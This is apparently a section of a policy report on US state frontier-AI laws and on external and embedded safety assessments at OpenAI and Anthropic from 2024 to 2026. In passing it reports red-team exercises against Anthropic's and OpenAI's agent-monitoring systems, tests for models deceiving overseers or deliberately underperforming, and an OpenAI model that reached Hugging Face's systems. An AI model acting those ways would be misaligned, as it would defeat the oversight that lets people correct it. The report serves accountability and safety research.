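The draft also had whistleblower clauses, which covered contractors. New York workers needed special protection less than Californians did, because New York's general labour law already lets them report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law.

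### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen led the effort to pass it. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, two years before California's would have begun.

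In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois legislators were already considering published safety plans and annual third-party audits. This was before California's committee proposed its clause, so Illinois did not simply revive an idea California had abandoned.

One state's audit can matter nationally because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. An auditor who examines a developer's safety practices for Illinois is also examining the practices behind the model that Californians use. This gives Illinois influence beyond its share of the AI industry, and it is one reason companies care so much about what individual states do.

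An annual audit, whoever conducts it, may come months after a model's launch. If the auditor last visited in January and the company launches a model in March, the model could be in use for ten months before anyone from outside examines how the company tested it. The audit might improve the next launch, but it would come too late to stop the one in March.

California's committee worried that there would be too few competent auditors before 2030. Illinois will need them by 2028, so if the committee was right, the first audits may be fairly superficial.

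### The demands and the three laws

The table compares the main demands from the former employees and their fellow Senate witnesses with the laws as enacted.

| Demand | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | No general requirement | Yearly audits, but no approval needed before release |
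| Audits | No; dropped between July and September 2025 | No; an earlier draft required them | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Licensed auditors | No | No | Auditors must be independent |
| Shared results | Public summaries of risk assessments; confidential summaries on internal use | Public safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | An independent auditor examines the company |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for staff who work on serious risks | General state law covers serious public dangers | General state law covers serious public dangers |
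| Power to block release | No | No | No |

None of the three states has enacted Saunders's main request, compulsory testing before and after deployment with the results shared. The least intrusive demand, that companies publish their safety plans, has been the most successful. Most leading developers had already promised to do so.

### Traces of the former employees

Former employees rarely appear in the official record of SB 53. The Assembly committee cites *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo and others, in a footnote on how soon AGI might arrive. The AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo leads, registered its support for the bill, but neither this nor the citation concerns what he saw at OpenAI.

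The former employees' clearest contribution is to the working group's chapter on whistleblowers, which cites the "Right to Warn" letter. SB 53's sponsors quoted that chapter to legislators as a reason to pass the bill. The link between the former employees and the statute is weaker than this suggests, because the group's experts credited a different source for the idea of protecting whistleblowers, and the bill already contained such protection.

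In September 2025, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Wiener's office published endorsements from eight supporters. They included academics, start-up founders and the head of a charitable foundation, but the office described none of them as a former employee of a frontier developer. SB 1047's sponsors, by contrast, had offered reporters interviews with three former OpenAI employees on the day of the veto. The sponsors may no longer have needed former employees' support because the new bill was much milder, the governor's own experts had laid the groundwork for it, and Anthropic supported it.

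Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI, but the company was a regulated business with its own interests. It said it preferred federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington", as quoted in CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. A law that made rivals publish what Anthropic already published would also have been a relatively small burden on it.

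By September 2026 the legislators behind all three laws wanted limits on the pace of AI development, which none of the laws provided. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, they asked developers to agree on limits that third parties could verify. They cited the recent hacking incidents and did not mention former employees. They said they were asking companies instead of waiting for legislatures because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

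If a developer wrote such a limit into its published framework and then broke it, California could impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer could, however, rewrite the framework before breaking the limit.

### Attempts to override the state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision on 1 July, two weeks before a California legislative committee added an audit requirement to SB 53.

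President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a judge that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law, or persuade Congress to act.

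Disclosure laws like SB 53 may be vulnerable under the First Amendment because, as Bommasani and colleagues warned, requiring a company to publish information can raise free speech problems. Courts are more likely to accept a requirement to disclose plain facts, such as whether outsiders tested a model, than one that forces a company to express a contested opinion. This gave California a reason to prefer simple disclosures, but it does not explain why the legislature removed the disclosure of simple facts about testers' access and independence.

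The practical argument for a single national law is that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different ones. California and New York already set different reporting deadlines, which is a real burden, though so far a small one for companies with revenue above $500 million. But overriding state laws before Congress has passed comparable rules would reduce developers' duties rather than make them more consistent. The original FRONTIER Act paired its override with federal requirements, which is easier to defend, but none of the three leading federal proposals in December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

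Under a compromise in SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if the reports never reach the state. The law also overrides local rules on managing catastrophic risks from frontier AI, so a city such as San Francisco cannot add its own. California's legislators apparently saw some merit in avoiding a patchwork of city rules.

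## Outside testing and auditing at the AI companies since 2024

Outsiders now see far more of the leading AI companies' work than they did when the "Right to Warn" letter appeared. In 2024 an outside tester typically received a nearly finished model for a short time. By October 2026 six people from a nonprofit had desks and laptops at Anthropic and could use roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff. That is deeper access than Saunders or Toner described to the Senate. But both wanted legal requirements, and the companies still decide which outsiders come in and what they may see.

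### Testing before the letter

OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in March 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The first were a team at the Alignment Research Center that also tested Anthropic's Claude. In December 2023, the team became a separate nonprofit, METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Google DeepMind also described outside testing of its first Gemini models in 2023 but didn't name the testers.

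Outside testing was more than a year old when the former employees published their letter, and the largest developers had already promised the White House more of it. But the testing was limited. In 2024 METR had to correct a belief that it officially oversaw the AI companies and would speak up if it found something alarming. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, without the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI worked with METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, on GPT-4o, whose launch Toner later criticised, after it had already released the text version.

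The US AI Safety Institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, nearly three weeks before the Senate hearing, so the testimony cannot have prompted them. They came twelve weeks after the letter, but the Biden administration had created the institute in 2023 partly to test advanced models. The institute and its British counterpart later tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The agreements did not let either government block a model's release.

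### More testers in 2025, and sometimes less time

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, OpenAI said it had worked with testers from the American and British government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said outside assessors had tested o3, its leading model that spring, and had received early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates.

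The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days for tests that had once taken months. METR said it had relatively little time to test o3. OpenAI attributed the shorter testing times to more efficient evaluations, which it had partly automated. Automation speeds up existing tests but helps much less with finding dangers nobody thought to test for. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

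The tests of GPT-5 that summer were broader. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Testers of cyber and biological risks tried the model with and without its safeguards. Several groups could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can reveal that the model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

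OpenAI also gave subject experts a version of the model that would answer any request, and asked them to test it on biological scenarios they devised themselves. The experts judged how much more it would help a novice than someone like themselves. The company in the running example left out almost exactly this step. No law required OpenAI to take it, and OpenAI could leave it out next time.

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, who needed written approval before publishing anything. The terms of the agreements and the outputs of unreleased models were confidential. A tester who found a serious danger before launch could tell OpenAI but needed its permission to warn anyone else. OpenAI offered to pay all the testers, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

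Publishing those terms was a step forward because readers could finally judge how free the testers were. There is also decent evidence that OpenAI listened to some of them. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss model, it checked how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. Outside assessors reviewed the method for several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final version in response. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

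That autumn, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low, and invited METR to criticise the argument. METR saw the unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, as VentureBeat reported. A rival has the expertise to find faults and a motive to look for them, but either company can end the arrangement.

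### From the finished model to the company

Even a long test of a finished model can miss the most important risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it. The danger depends partly on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. An outsider with access only to the model can't examine those controls.

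METR had made a similar argument in January 2025, and Toner had asked for disclosure of internal use before that. METR began to act on its argument in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot in which it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. The four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

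In March a METR employee published the results of a three-week exercise attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The exercise revealed several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also revealed new weaknesses.

These outsiders could publish unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR found that the relevant section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures could have passed the same section.

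### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give METR "employee-like access". This made METR an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing, staff-like access inside a company. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. It was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

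METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with combined time equal to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models.

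The team tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they were very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The best evidence that this kind of access is worth having comes from the differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than double. METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading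 indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On paper, METR has a strong right to publish. Anthropic cannot veto a report, and can require redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). These terms are far better than OpenAI's in 2025, which required written approval.

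In practice the categories were broad enough that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but on many points they have to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

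Deep access may pose a lasting problem because the more an assessor learns about how a company builds its models, the more of the assessor's evidence will be commercially valuable to a competitor.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI too. The arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire were narrower.

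Apollo Research has the largest role of the four for which staffing is known. Six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

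METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it fits poorly with what Saunders meant by third-party testing.

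The restrictions on talking to staff drew the most criticism. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also objected that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

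Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If the engineer who noticed the missing biologist worked at OpenAI, she might have to be on an approved list before she could explain the problem to an assessor, and Apollo could not publish her account on its own. An approved list also works against the anonymity that the 2024 letter asked for.

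She would also struggle to find an assessor, because none of the four groups is responsible for checking OpenAI's tests for biological weapons risk. The pilots cover models' loyalty to their developers and OpenAI's ability to detect misbehaviour.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, so an assessor may have to wait before publishing.

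Under the agreement, Transluce will report its full, unredacted findings directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, and it can also take disputes over access to the committee. This gives its work more force than an ordinary report would have, because the committee can halt a release, but only over a danger it knows about.

### Compared with what Saunders and Toner asked for

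| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does a law require it? | No | No |
| How independent are the assessors? | Unpaid, but METR uses free model access | Transluce is unpaid and OpenAI vets its staff; Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | Selected models, training records and tests; no internal Slack |
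| Can they publish? | Yes; no veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in listed categories | Yes; OpenAI can request redactions and delays, and Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
| Can they stop a release? | No | No, but Transluce reports to a committee that can |

Saunders wanted compulsory testing and compulsory sharing of the results. Both companies now share much more than in 2024, but either could end its programme when the current agreements expire. The licensed auditors Toner proposed do not exist. She did not ask for auditors who could block a launch, so the lack of that power does not fall short of her proposal.

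METR has the strongest claim to independence because of how it raises money. According to its own account of its funding, it refuses donations from AI companies and from frontier developers' employees. It raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months of 2026. But it still depends on the companies for access. A company that disliked a report could decline to have METR back, and a reviewer who knows this may soften a sentence without anyone asking. METR's May review of Anthropic suggests that it has so far avoided doing so.

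Mowshowitz reported that some former OpenAI safety researchers found OpenAI's conditions unacceptable. He was more positive, and thought people should welcome useful investigations by credible groups "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", but also say clearly that Altman had not kept his promise.

### Former employees who became outside checkers

Some former OpenAI staff had moved from arguing for outside checks to building them before the 2024 campaign began. Paul Christiano, who had led language model alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, set up the team there that became METR. Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024 as its head of AI safety. Neither signed the June letter, but they probably did more to establish outside testing than any of its signatories.

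Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI is a nonprofit that aims to make independent audits of frontier developers normal. At launch it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target. It planned mainly to develop standards and build support for audits, rather than conduct them itself.

Its main proposal is a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how confident an outsider can be in a company's claims, based on how much the outsider could examine. The first level resembles the outside testing that companies were already buying, with limited time and access. At the fourth, auditors would check continuously and could detect a company actively trying to deceive them. Brundage had in mind something reliable enough for rival countries to base a treaty on.

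A scale like AVERI's would help distinguish assessments that now share a label. Both OpenAI's 2025 tests and METR's stay at Anthropic count as "third-party assessment", but a company could have hidden a dangerous result from its testers much more easily in the first case. METR read the private risk report, which puts its assessment well above AVERI's lowest level. It is still far from the highest, because Anthropic chose what kind of work METR would do and a team of six could not search everything.

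It is doubtful that anyone can yet audit these companies the way an accountant checks a company's books against agreed rules. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies rarely make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to prove false, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. A good score on an honesty test may mean only that the model learned in training to pass such tests. She would rather have companies publish the evidence so that many researchers could debate it and develop standards through that debate.

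Cotra's objection applies more strongly to pass-or-fail certificates than to inspections by outsiders. METR could tell that a public report and a private one gave different impressions without an agreed standard. But redactions are an obstacle to her remedy, because companies are often least willing to release the evidence that outsiders most need to debate.

### Why the companies opened up

No known company statement credits the former employees who campaigned in 2024 with any of these arrangements. Anthropic attributes its October announcement to a pledge that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026 and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord.

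The security incidents of 2026 best explain the timing of the public promises. Altman made his after details of the Hugging Face attack "shook the AI field", in NPR's words. METR helped investigate the attack by reading thousands of logs on company laptops, so OpenAI had already seen what outsiders could do with deep access.

But the incidents cannot explain all of the growth in outside access. METR's pilot with four companies and its three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring both took place before the summer. The incidents seem to have led chief executives to promise publicly what had been an experiment among specialists.

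The government's influence is hard to separate from the companies' own choices. OpenAI announced its agreements six weeks before the White House's deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. A company that expects an order may act first so that it can design the arrangement itself, which makes its decision only partly voluntary.

State law looks like a weaker cause. California's disclosure rule makes it slightly embarrassing for a large developer to have used no outside testers, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. Neither law requires anyone to work inside a company and read its training records.

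Investors probably influenced Anthropic's decision to let assessors in. The company was planning to go public at a valuation above $2 trillion and needed to reassure buyers that safety problems would not disrupt its plans. Its investor presentation covered its safety measures at length, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Business customers may have wanted similar reassurance, though neither company has cited customer demand as a reason for admitting assessors.

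The case for influence is stronger for current employees than for the former employees of 2024. Current employees had appealed in July for the means to slow AI development, and some voiced their fears publicly in September, the month Amodei and Altman made their pledges. Executives also have a strong reason to listen to them, because they need to keep scarce researchers. But the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed both staff and executives, so it is hard to tell how much the employees added to a reaction that the incidents would have produced anyway.

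### The argument for keeping it voluntary

OpenAI defends its limited programme by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and says they can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. This is reasonable for a first attempt. A law written in 2024 might have focused on testing finished models before release, just as evaluators were concluding that such testing was not enough. Companies and assessors could change their approach within months, without waiting for a legislature.

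The need for secrecy also complicates outside testing. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. Giving outsiders access also creates more ways for the material to leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believed that they had reached nothing sensitive, but a company about to share details of its next model would be right to ask about METR's security.

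Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits where METR's staff work, but critics can best reply that bank examiners work for the government, and that a bank cannot choose them, decide what they may read, or remove them. Critics also point to conflicts of interest in the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation. Transluce, which agreed to OpenAI's terms, says that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other kinds of public oversight.

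Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need not only access but also expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat an analysis based on redacted data.

A committee of the British House of Commons ran into this limit in late November, when it asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), broadly accepted METR's conclusions, called them serious, and conceded that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but not for withholding them from a parliamentary committee that would keep them confidential.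 He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.
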